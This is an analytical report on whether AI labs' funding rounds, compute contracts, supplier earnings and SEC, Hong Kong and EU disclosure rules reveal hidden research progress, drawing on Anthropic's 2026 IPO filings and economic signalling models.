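# Funding rounds, chip orders and capital spending as evidence of an AI company's internal progress

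## Why look at an AI company's money and hardware orders to judge its research?

In the AI industry, a lab is a company that develops frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Some labs are independent, such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Others belong to a larger group, as Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Labs keep most of their research private, but they need enormous sums of money and large amounts of hardware, and some information about how they get them becomes public. Investors announce funding rounds, and suppliers report big orders. A lab that wants to sell shares to the public must first publish a prospectus, a long document on its business and finances. The American version is Form S-1, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. Analysts search this public information for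 evidence about the labs' research. Whether they can find any depends on what labs use the hardware for and how early they have to order it.

### What compute is for, and when a lab pays for it

Compute is computing capacity, mostly specialised chips together with the data centres and power that keep them running. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal settings using huge amounts of text, code and practice problems, and can occupy large data centres for months. Researchers also run experiments, which are smaller jobs to test an idea before risking a full training run on it. Serving customers takes more chips, since every chatbot reply uses some chip time. Labs now also run AI agents internally, programs that write code, launch experiments and check results with little supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure of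 about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. Capacity for training, experiments and internal work is called research compute, and capacity for answering customers is called serving compute.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and related infrastructure between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same months of 2025. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion of the 2026 total. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, went to training, research and internal use, and the small remainder to free access to Claude. These figures make it reasonable to hope that chip orders are related to research. But Anthropic runs its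 compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given order is for research.

New computing capacity takes time to build. Someone has to find a site, secure the power, put up the building and fill it with chips that may not have been made yet. The time between ordering capacity and being able to use it is the lead time, and Anthropic ties its 2026 revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Suppliers want a purchase commitment before they build, which the lab often has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion on such terms. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026. Only $70.7 billion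 of that falls due in the year to September 2027, and much of the rest runs through 2045.

Labs can also buy compute at short notice, at a higher price per unit. Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, blames that purchase for turning a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss. So a lab that orders too little pays extra later or turns customers away. Ordering too much is worse, because the bills are fixed and the income isn't. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, treats this mismatch as a serious threat to the company's margins if demand slows. Anthropic told prospective investors in its prospectus that its ability to build and sell models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities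 of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A large order is therefore a forecast, made a year or more ahead by people who will lose a great deal of money if it is wrong.

### Progress without new hardware

Better training methods, data and model designs also let researchers train a stronger model on the same chips, or an equally strong one with less compute. OpenAI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. People made those improvements, but in a software-only loop AI systems would make them, and each better system would speed up the next improvement while the hardware stayed fixed.

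The 44-fold figure comes from a model of the loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. Two things could stop the loop from accelerating. Improvements may get harder to find faster than AI researchers get better at finding them. Or the lab may reach a compute limit, where more AI research labour adds little because experiments are waiting for chips. Forethought thinks an accelerating loop is plausible but not certain.

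If AI capability depended mainly on ever larger data centres, outsiders would have some warning of a jump, because they could see the construction, the grid connection and the orders to suppliers. Most proposals for governing AI rely on this warning, either by tracking the stock and flow of chips or by requiring safety tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. A lab that got much better results from chips it already owned could avoid triggering either measure, and its models might become far more capable before anyone had revised the safeguards designed for earlier ones.

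Software can also improve faster than new hardware arrives. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the software loop with loops in which AI designs better chips or robots build more chip factories. Factories take years to build, whereas Forethought estimates that a new leading model takes roughly three months to train and that smaller adjustments to an existing model take less. If a hardware order takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, a lab could train four to six models in succession before receiving it.

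Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. They also report that it "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still set the research direction and made the important decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives only "20XX?" as the date for "closing the loop", the stage at which agents build and train models.

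Outsiders know these figures because the companies chose to release them. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research complain that each lab discloses such information voluntarily, occasionally and by its own measures. They write that even in the most extensive independent assessment so far, redactions removed most of the decisive evidence. Funding and hardware contracts are appealing as evidence because the other party keeps its own accounts, and companies don't sign contracts for tens of billions of dollars just to make an impression.

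### From private knowledge to a public order

An AI company's spending can be evidence of research progress it hasn't made public. Suppose managers at a lab privately learn that agents built on a new model finish research projects in half the usual time. They now expect the lab to be able to do more and to have good use for more chips, so they raise more money or order more capacity than they had planned. An outsider who sees that the lab's known business doesn't account for the order might infer that the lab has made such a discovery.

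Spending can be a poor guide to an AI company's research progress because managers may not know how fast their own research is moving. Software progress is hard to measure even with full access, and new abilities are harder to quantify than savings in compute. Labs track measures such as the share of code that AI writes, but it is unclear how these relate to progress, since agents can write ten times as much code without finding ten times as many improvements.

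Labs plan for better models, so managers may also learn of a real advance and leave their spending plans unchanged. If they already assumed, when placing last year's orders, that agents would have taken over a good part of the research by now, they don't need new contracts when those agents arrive.

Even if a lab's expectations rise, it may not order more chips. Suppliers may have nothing to sell for a year, or the lab may move chips from customers to researchers, which is easy when both draw on a shared pool. Customers would then notice tighter usage limits, but no contract would change. The software-only loop need not lead to an order either, since by definition its gains come on hardware the lab already has. Fundraising is an even weaker guide, because the lab may not yet have spent the money on computing capacity. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, equal to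 80 per cent of everything it had raised since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

An AI company's largest deals can be harder for outsiders to see than its smaller ones. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the newsletter writer capefearadvisors found that Google and Amazon, whose contracts with Anthropic were the two largest by the writer's count, reported them only within company-wide totals. A smaller agreement with SpaceX, at $1.25 billion a month, had its own entry in SpaceX's prospectus.

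I suspect outsiders can usually see what an AI company orders but not why. In September 2026, 22V Research (2026) concluded from a conference call held by Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with chips, that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts of capacity in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. (Data-centre operators measure size by electrical power; one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) These figures don't show whether the chips will train models, run research agents or answer customers. Anthropic has attributed some of its buying to growing demand for Claude. It did so in a funding announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, which mentions up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from Google and Broadcom. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times its level a year before, so that demand would explain a very large order even without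 a research breakthrough.

### How far an observation should move an opinion

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a man in a windowless office wonders whether the morning forecast was for rain, and a colleague walks in with an umbrella. If she brings one on 80 per cent of the days with a rainy forecast and on 10 per cent of the others, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, which is 8. He multiplies his prior odds by this ratio. If one forecast in five is for rain, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the umbrella raises them to 8 to 4, a probability of about 67 per cent. A second colleague carries an umbrella every day. Hers is equally probable under either forecast, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

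If a lab buys all the compute it can get, whatever happens in its research, its orders reveal little about that research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab whose research has suddenly sped up has a 95 per cent chance of signing a huge contract within six months, and a lab with ordinary progress and booming sales has a 90 per cent chance. The contract is then only about 1.06 times as likely from the first lab as from the second, so even the largest contract in the industry's history may barely change an observer's opinion. An order is stronger evidence if its size, timing, kind of chip or some other feature would be surprising from a lab that was merely selling well.

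A colleague's umbrella is evidence of rain only because it is evidence of the forecast the colleague saw. Similarly, a chip order is evidence of what managers expect, and it is evidence of the company's results only to the extent that those expectations are sound. The penalty for a wrong forecast makes it likely that managers are sincere, but they can still be wrong, and managers at several labs can share the same mistaken view of the future.

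Some financial figures reflect past results rather than forecasts. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the cost of serving customers grew about 2.3-fold, so each dollar spent on serving brought in far more revenue than before. These figures are an imperfect measure of research progress, because prices also affect them and, as Tom's Hardware points out, a chip shortage helped hold down serving costs.

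All of these are facts about money from which an outsider guesses at research. Labs also make direct statements. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* picked out Anthropic's claims that Claude made 90 per cent of contributions to its codebase in September 2026 and that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In November the software developer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic on what it calls compute multipliers, software advances that build on one another and that Claude may one day discover by itself. The 90 per cent figure is a claimed result, whereas the remark about Claude's future discoveries is an expectation, as is Anthropic's announcement that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

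A company's direct statement about its research removes most of the guesswork for outsiders, though the company chooses what to measure and when to report it, and it has shares to sell. Even so, a specific claim about automated research in a prospectus should usually carry a higher likelihood ratio than a chip order, because a lab without such automation could easily order chips but would find the claim hard to write.

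Outsiders have five main sources of evidence. Funding rounds are sales of shares, usually to private investors, and they reveal an amount and a valuation. Investor communications are the presentations, letters and meetings in which managers explain their plans to investors they hope to attract. Supply contracts bind a lab to cloud companies, chip makers and data-centre owners. Supplier earnings are those companies' quarterly results and the calls on which their executives discuss them. Public-company filings are the documents that securities law requires, such as a prospectus. These sources overlap a good deal. For example, Broadcom's business with Anthropic has come up on Broadcom's conference call, in the funding announcement and in the prospectus, and an analyst who multiplied in a separate likelihood ratio for each mention would quite possibly be counting one order three times.

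## What must be disclosed, by whom and how soon?

In the United States, what a company must publish depends mainly on whether the public can buy its shares. A private lab can raise tens of billions of dollars and have to file only one short public form. A listed lab must publish accounts several times a year and certain news within days. Most of the big suppliers are also listed, but their reports mention a lab only where it matters to the supplier's own results.

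The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of stock markets, sets most of these rules. Its chair, Paul Atkins, wants to rewrite many of them. *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), an article by the law firm A&O Shearman, gives early 2027 as the date for the final versions of some major proposals. The existing rules apply until then.

### Private share sales

US companies may sell shares privately without a prospectus if they sell mainly to wealthy or professional investors. Most use a set of exemptions called Regulation D, which requires them to file a notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The company must name its directors and senior executives and give the date of the first sale, the amount on offer, the amount sold so far and the number of investors. It doesn't have to give the valuation, the price per share, the investors' names or any accounts.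 The only use of the money it has to disclose is how much will go to the executives and directors it has named.

So Form D can show that a lab raised money, but not why. The lab may not have to file one at all, because a company selling to a handful of large investors can rely on an exemption in the Securities Act itself, which requires no filing. Forms from funds that brokers set up to buy into a single lab can also mislead analysts. Such a fund may carry the lab's name, but the lab receives nothing if the fund buys from existing shareholders.

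A private company can stay at this level of disclosure for a long time. It has to start filing regular reports if it lists its shares on an exchange or has roughly 2,000 shareholders, not counting staff who received their shares as pay.

### From a confidential draft to a public prospectus

A company that wants to list can first send the SEC a draft prospectus confidentially. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had done so, without giving a price or number of shares. SEC staff comment on the draft privately, and the company revises it. The company then publishes the prospectus and the earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings at which managers pitch the shares to large investors. Congress set this minimum by law for smaller companies, and SEC staff ask large ones to follow it in return for the confidential review.

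Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, 147 days after submitting the draft. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company set a price range on 10 November, 15 days after publication, and trading began on 19 November. In early September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) noted that no public document yet contained audited figures for the company's growth or margins.

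Journalists published some figures before the formal accounts appeared. On 29 September Reuters reported from the confidential draft that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade. *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue on 14 October, two weeks after the quarter ended. The formal accounts, published on 2 November, gave a slightly higher figure of $16.96 billion.

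Even a public prospectus can omit important figures. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reported that the October version withheld the total of the company's computing commitments, so readers had to estimate it. MarketWatch added up the individual deals and arrived at as much as $807 billion. A week after the prospectus came out, an amended version gave the total as $895.4 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The two figures rest on different definitions, so error alone doesn't explain the gap.

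Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) omits the number of shares, the price and the proceeds, which companies normally fill in at the end, and its cover warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed". The SEC staff's comments on the drafts come out later, at least 20 business days after the SEC clears the offering, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. They may be worth reading, since staff often press a company to explain a claim or figure it would have preferred to leave vague.

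### Regular reports, and when Anthropic's first one is due

A listed US company files three quarterly reports a year, on Form 10-Q, and covers the fourth quarter in an annual report, Form 10-K. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) gives the quarterly deadline as 40 days after the quarter ends for larger established filers and 45 for the rest. The annual report is due 60, 75 or 90 days after the fiscal year ends, depending on the type of company.

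Anthropic has the slowest reporting deadlines, although its offer price valued it at about $1.1 trillion. It ticked the box for a "non-accelerated filer" because a company can't join the fastest group until it has been filing reports for 12 months. The amended prospectus already contained third-quarter results (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), and companies don't file a separate quarterly report for the fourth quarter, so Anthropic's first regular report as a listed company is the annual report for 2026, due by 31 March 2027. Its first quarterly report is due in mid-May.

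Investors may not have to wait that long for the main figures, because companies usually announce results before they file the full report. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* quotes a market strategist who expects the annual results in January. Anthropic's shareholders have a reason to want them early, since up to 1.7 billion more shares become eligible for sale on the second trading day after the company publishes the results. If Anthropic took all the time the law allows, outsiders would wait 182 days after the last balance sheet in the prospectus to see the next one. Forethought estimates that this is long enough to train two leading models.

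In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file a half-yearly report, Form 10-S, instead of quarterly ones, with the same content as today's quarterly form. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) lists this as a proposed rule, and A&O Shearman still described it as a proposal on 23 November. A day later, professors at the Wharton business school argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

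The change could delay by months what outsiders learn from a lab's accounts. At present, a company with Anthropic's deadlines that signs a contract on 1 January has to reflect it in accounts published by mid-May. Under half-yearly reporting, it could wait until mid-August. For a contract signed on 1 July, the deadline would move from mid-November to the end of the following March.

Companies would choose between quarterly and half-yearly reporting each year by ticking a box on the annual report, so Anthropic could choose half-yearly reporting as early as March 2027 if the rule were in force by then. It might publish quarterly figures anyway. The schedule for when its insiders may sell shares refers to results for each of the first three quarters of 2027, and Nasdaq has its own rule on quarterly information, which the SEC's proposal doesn't change. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual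 Reporting for Public Companies* notes that half-yearly filers could still issue earnings releases for the first and third quarters. But a release can contain much less than a Form 10-Q, and could easily leave out the notes that describe purchase commitments.

A second proposal would keep Anthropic on the slower deadlines for longer. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* reports that the SEC wants a newly listed company to wait 60 months instead of 12 before it can join the group with the fastest deadlines.

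### Contracts signed between reports

A listed company must announce some events on Form 8-K within four business days instead of waiting for its next report. One of these events is signing a "material definitive agreement", a binding contract that matters to investors, but the duty covers only contracts outside the ordinary course of business. Labs buy compute and chip makers sell chips in the ordinary course of business, so at first sight the rule exempts nearly every contract that an outsider would want to see.

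The exception doesn't cover a contract that the company's business substantially depends on. The SEC's example is a contract to buy the major part of the goods or services the company needs. A lab that got most of its compute from one cloud company would probably have to announce that contract, but a lab with seven suppliers could plausibly argue that it doesn't substantially depend on any one of them. The company makes this judgement itself, and outsiders can't dispute it without seeing the contract.

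Leases come under a different part of the form. A company must announce any material lease obligation within the same four business days, with no exception for ordinary business. Two deals that give a lab the same chips for the same money may therefore become public months apart. The lab would have to announce a lease of the machines within that deadline, but a contract for a cloud service that runs on them may appear only as part of a total in the next quarterly report. Accountants distinguish the two largely by whether the customer controls particular machines. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports a $161.2 billion equipment lease with Broadcom among Anthropic's commitments. A lease of that size signed after the listing would almost certainly need an 8-K.

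Either party can announce more than the law requires, and a supplier with a famous new customer often wants to. The announcements that reach the press are therefore selective and probably skew toward good news. A lab that cut an order would have less reason to announce it, though ending a material contract early can also require an 8-K.

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") covers what managers of listed companies tell investors in conversation. If a manager deliberately gives important unpublished information to an analyst or a shareholder, the company must give it to everyone at the same time. If the manager does so by accident, the company has until the start of the next trading day, or 24 hours if that is later, to make it public. The rule doesn't force anyone to speak, and it lets a company share information with people who agree to keep it secret, which usually covers suppliers and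 banks.

Private labs are under no such rule. They can show a slide about automated research to only 20 chosen investors, and outsiders then learn of it only if one of them leaks it. Going public could make a lab more guarded in these meetings, since it would have to share any striking remark with the whole market.

### What the accounts may leave out

Much of the useful information in company accounts is given as totals without names. A US-listed company must report that a single customer brings in 10 per cent or more of its revenue, and how much, but it may call that customer "Customer A". The largest contracts can be the hardest to see, partly because this threshold rises with the supplier's revenue. A supplier with $5 billion of annual revenue would have to report a customer paying $500 million. For a cloud group with $400 billion the threshold is $40 billion, so it would not have to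 report a lab paying $39 billion a year under this rule.

Suppliers also publish their remaining performance obligations, the value of contracted sales they haven't yet delivered, and say roughly when they expect to turn them into revenue. This is the closest thing in a supplier's accounts to a public record of future compute, but it combines all customers in one total. Companies are also allowed to leave out contracts that were due to last a year or less, and many that charge by use. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter could therefore be missing from its suppliers' totals. This omission matters because a lab that suddenly needed more capacity would probably buy short-term compute first.

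A buyer must disclose its material purchase commitments and leases and indicate when the payments fall due. It doesn't have to name every supplier, and it counts only amounts that are fixed or have a minimum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) noted that Anthropic's stated total left out a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, which would add between a sixth and a fifth to it. The slightly higher total in the final prospectus also excludes deals without a fixed dollar amount.

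Accounts must show how much a company spent on research and development, but no rule makes a lab separate research compute from serving compute.

If a contract is important enough, the company has to file the document itself. Since 2019, companies have been able to redact parts of it without asking the SEC first, as long as those parts aren't material and the company treats them as confidential. The SEC can still ask to see the full text. In a chip or cloud contract, companies are most likely to redact prices, volumes and delivery dates. A reader may learn who signed, how long the contract lasts and how either side can end it, but not how many chips the lab ordered or when they will arrive.

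### Europe and Hong Kong

Most other countries require accounts less often than the United States does. EIN Presswire's *The End of Quarterly Reporting in the United States?* reports that the European Union dropped mandatory quarterly reports in 2013 and the United Kingdom in 2014, although many companies there still publish quarterly figures by choice.

Hong Kong's disclosure rules apply to two Chinese labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed there in January 2026. Companies on its main board must publish half-year results within two months of the period's end and annual results within three. They also disclose more about their suppliers than American companies do. The annual report gives the share of purchases that came from the largest supplier and from the five largest together, unless the five make up less than 30 per cent. The report need not name the suppliers, but a jump in either share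 from one year to the next could point to a large new compute contract.

Hong Kong and the European Union also impose a general duty, which US law lacks, to publish inside information promptly. Inside information is unpublished news that would probably move the share price, and a breakthrough in automated research could well qualify. But Hong Kong lets a company withhold a trade secret as long as it stays confidential, and the EU lets a company delay publication if publishing would harm its legitimate interests and the delay wouldn't mislead the public. A lab that could keep its breakthrough secret would have a good case for doing so in either place.

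### Do governments require reports of compute purchases?

For a short time the United States required reports on large computing clusters. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect them from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster. The reports had to state where the cluster was and how much computing power it had. The order also required reports from companies training very large models. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry.

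The initial threshold was a set of machines in one data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. That is very roughly 50,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then the standard for AI training, depending on how precise the calculations are. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which would also have covered clusters that a company planned to acquire within six months.

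President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never completed the rule. The public would not have seen the reports anyway, because the Defense Production Act protects business information that companies submit in confidence. But officials might have learned of a new cluster before it appeared in any company's accounts. No comparable federal reporting requirement seems to have replaced the order.

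The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 operations of training, or after the company knows that it will. The requirement depends on training, so a lab can buy any number of chips without notifying the Commission. US officials can see some foreign orders because sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to certain countries. For domestic orders, a government without a special arrangement with the lab has little information beyond public filings.

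### The three parts of the signal lag

The signal lag is the time between a change inside a lab and its correct recognition by outsiders. It has three parts. During the decision lag, managers notice the change and act on it by signing a contract or raising money. The disclosure lag runs from that act to the first public trace of it. The attribution lag then lasts until outsiders work out why the lab acted. The law governs only the disclosure lag, which the table gives for each of the five sources of evidence under current US rules.

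| Source | Who reports | Legal or usual delay | Detail shown | Is the lab named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding rounds | The lab, on Form D; often the lab or its investors in a press release | 15 days after the first sale; no deadline for a press release | Amount offered and sold, number of investors; a valuation only if someone announces it | Yes |
| Investor communications | The lab's managers | Private lab: no duty. Listed lab: at once, or about a day after a slip | Whatever managers choose to tell | Yes |
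| Supply contracts | Any listed party to the contract | Four business days if an 8-K is due; otherwise the next regular report, or never | Main terms, often without prices or volumes | Usually, if a party announces the contract |
| Supplier earnings | Listed cloud companies, chip makers and data-centre owners | Usually three to six weeks after the quarter; by law 40 or 45 days for a quarter and 60 to 90 for a year | Total undelivered sales, customers above 10 per cent of revenue, executives' remarks | Often not |
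| Public-company filings | Listed labs, and the parent groups of others | Prospectus: 15 days before the roadshow. Then 40 or 45 days for a quarter and 60 to 90 for a year | Full accounts, total commitments, risks | Yes, though a parent group may not report its lab separately |

An invented example shows how the delays add up. Suppose that in early January a lab's research agents become twice as fast. Managers take time to confirm the gain, spend weeks negotiating a cloud contract and sign it on 1 June. They treat the contract as ordinary business and don't announce it. On 14 August the lab's quarterly report shows a jump in total commitments, which analysts attribute to customer demand. In November the lab publishes figures on automated research, and some of the analysts change their minds.

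The whole process takes about ten months, including a 74-day disclosure lag. If the SEC had required immediate publication, analysts would have seen the contract in June but might still have misread it until November. Disclosure rules would shorten the attribution lag only if they required companies to explain what the compute was for, and none of the rules above does.

The lags can also be much shorter. Managers who expect a research advance may order the hardware before it happens, which makes the decision lag negative. A leak can cut the disclosure lag to a few days. No law limits the attribution lag, which may never end if the lab doesn't explain the order and nobody else finds out the reason for it.

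## What do funding rounds and investor presentations reveal?

When a lab raises money, the press usually reports the amount and the valuation within days, well before the lab publishes any accounts. Outsiders then have to work out what the lab's managers knew when they sought the money. Economists call this problem asymmetric information, and since the 1970s they have studied what buyers can infer from the behaviour of a better-informed seller. Their models give little support to the idea that a lab expecting a breakthrough will raise more money.

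### What a seller's choices give away

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who can't tell productive applicants from unproductive ones but can see how much education each has. Productive workers are worth 2 to the employer and the others are worth 1. Each unit of education takes half a unit of effort for a productive worker and a full unit for an unproductive one. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker who studies ends up with 2 minus 0.75, or 1.25, which is better than the 1 they would get without studying. An unproductive worker would end up with only 0.5, so they don't study. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, even though in this example studying makes nobody more productive. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units works, but none would if education took the same effort for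 both groups.

An AI lab's action is evidence of a breakthrough if it would be riskier for a lab without one. A ten-year chip contract meets this test because a lab making ordinary progress is more likely to end up paying for capacity it can't use. Taking an investor's money doesn't, since nearly every lab would like more money on good terms.

Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, looked at an entrepreneur who sells part of a project and keeps the rest. Keeping a large share leaves much of the owner's wealth in one risky place, which is worth it only if the owner expects the project to do well. Investors therefore infer a better project when the owner keeps more of it. In the paper's worked example, the return they infer from a retained share α is

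μ(α) = −bZ[ln(1 − α) + α] + C

where b is the owner's dislike of risk, Z is the risk specific to the project, and C is the return that just justifies paying for it. An owner who keeps nothing (α = 0) gets credit only for C, and the inferred return climbs steeply as α approaches 1. Founders who privately expected a leap should, on this model, sell as few of their own shares as they can.

*Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions* (Myers and Majluf, 1984) shows how a share sale can be a sign that a company is worth less than investors thought. In its example, a company needs 100 for a new project and can raise it only by selling shares. The company is in one of two equally likely situations, and only the managers know which. In the good one, the existing business is worth 150 and the project would add 20. In the bad one, the figures are 50 and 10. If the company sold shares either way,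 investors would value the old shares at 115, the average of the two totals. In the good situation, the old shareholders would then own 115/215 of a company worth 270. Their stake would be worth about 144, less than the 150 they would have if the company did nothing. Managers acting for existing shareholders therefore sell only in the bad situation. Investors work this out, so the old shares fall to 60 as soon as the company announces a sale.

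Myers and Majluf cite three studies in which share prices fell, on average, when companies announced new shares. One also looked at debt and found no significant effect. These results fit their model, in which a company does best to spend its own cash and next best to borrow, because a loan's repayment depends less than a share's value on what only the managers know.

The result changes if the project is valuable enough. If its value in the good situation rises from 20 to 100, the company sells shares in both situations, so investors learn nothing from the sale. A lab whose agents had started to speed up its research, and which needed cash for chips, would probably be in this position.

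So a lab that privately expects a big advance should spend its cash, borrow if it can, and delay selling shares until outsiders have seen the results, whereas a lab short of cash will sell anyway. But both finance models assume a fixed project size. A lab whose research had become more productive might want more chips and raise more money to buy them. Theory alone doesn't settle whether this effect outweighs the incentive to delay.

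### Microsoft and GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later told *Wired* that he first tried GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. In October 2022 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the companies were in advanced talks on more funding. On 23 January 2023, 50 days before GPT-4's release, Microsoft announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment", which press reports put at about $10 billion.

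An outsider would have had a better chance of reading the deal correctly in October than in January. OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022 was reportedly under $30 million, so in October its sales could hardly explain why Microsoft wanted to invest billions. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and by January an outsider could reasonably have taken the investment for a bet on ChatGPT. Microsoft also had a commercial motive, since OpenAI agreed to buy cloud capacity only from Microsoft and would pay part of the money back that way.

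Even an observer who guessed right would have learned only that OpenAI had a much better model. The deal gave no evidence of how soon the next one would arrive.

### Labs that raised billions with nothing to sell

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The founders said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a reported $32 billion. Its valuation rose more than sixfold in seven months, although it hadn't released a model.

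Sutskever may have shown his investors something remarkable, but they may equally have been paying for his record. Spence would call that record an index, a characteristic that buyers can observe and the seller can't alter. If investors were paying for his record, the high price is no evidence of what he has done since.

Investors have gone further with start-ups founded on the idea of self-improving AI. Ricursive Intelligence, which two former Google researchers set up to have AI design the chips it runs on, raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026, about two months after its launch. Recursive Superintelligence, which aims to automate AI research, was reportedly valued at a similar amount in its first months. Neither company had had much time to produce results, so investors were paying for an idea and a team.

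If investors will pay billions for the hope of self-improving AI, a large funding round at an established lab can be explained without a secret result, so it is weaker evidence of internal progress. A $10 billion investment in a company with almost no revenue was startling in 2022 but would be much less so now.

### What labs tell investors

Myers and Majluf point out that a company can't inform investors by announcing great prospects while withholding the details, because every company has a reason to make the same announcement. A pitch becomes useful evidence when it contains a figure that someone can check.

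In late 2022 OpenAI reportedly told investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. By the end of 2024 its annualised revenue, or run rate (usually one month's sales multiplied by 12), was about $5.5 billion, according to Finance News Network's *OpenAI hits US$10bn in annual recurring revenue* (2025). OpenAI's managers had the best information available and their forecast was still far too low, which suggests that even a lab's managers don't know how much a new model will earn.

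Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors was bolder. According to TechCrunch, which obtained it that April, the company planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as any then available. Anthropic also said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. The company was right to expect high costs. The Indian Express reports that it spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 alone.

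The prediction of an unassailable lead looks poor so far. OpenAI had more revenue than Anthropic until the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic made $11.6 billion and OpenAI made $6.7 billion. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which the Financial Times, as cited in Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, saw as an attempt to show that OpenAI had retaken the technical lead. Anthropic now warns that cheaper models that anyone can download could push down its prices. But both companies were already among the leaders in 2023, and the pitch may still be right that other companies won't catch up with them.

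OpenAI's longer forecasts can't be checked for years. In June 2025 it was reportedly aiming for $125 billion of revenue by 2029. In February 2026 it gave investors a figure of more than $280 billion for 2030, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI forecasts revenue to surpass US$280bil by 2030* (2026). Its expectations had risen, unless it had already expected sales to more than double between 2029 and 2030. Meanwhile, its spending figure fell from $1.4 trillion "in the coming years" to about $600 billion by 2030. This could mean that OpenAI expected to earn more from each chip, but the two spending figures cover different periods, and a company in the middle of a funding round has good reason to present a plan that looks affordable.

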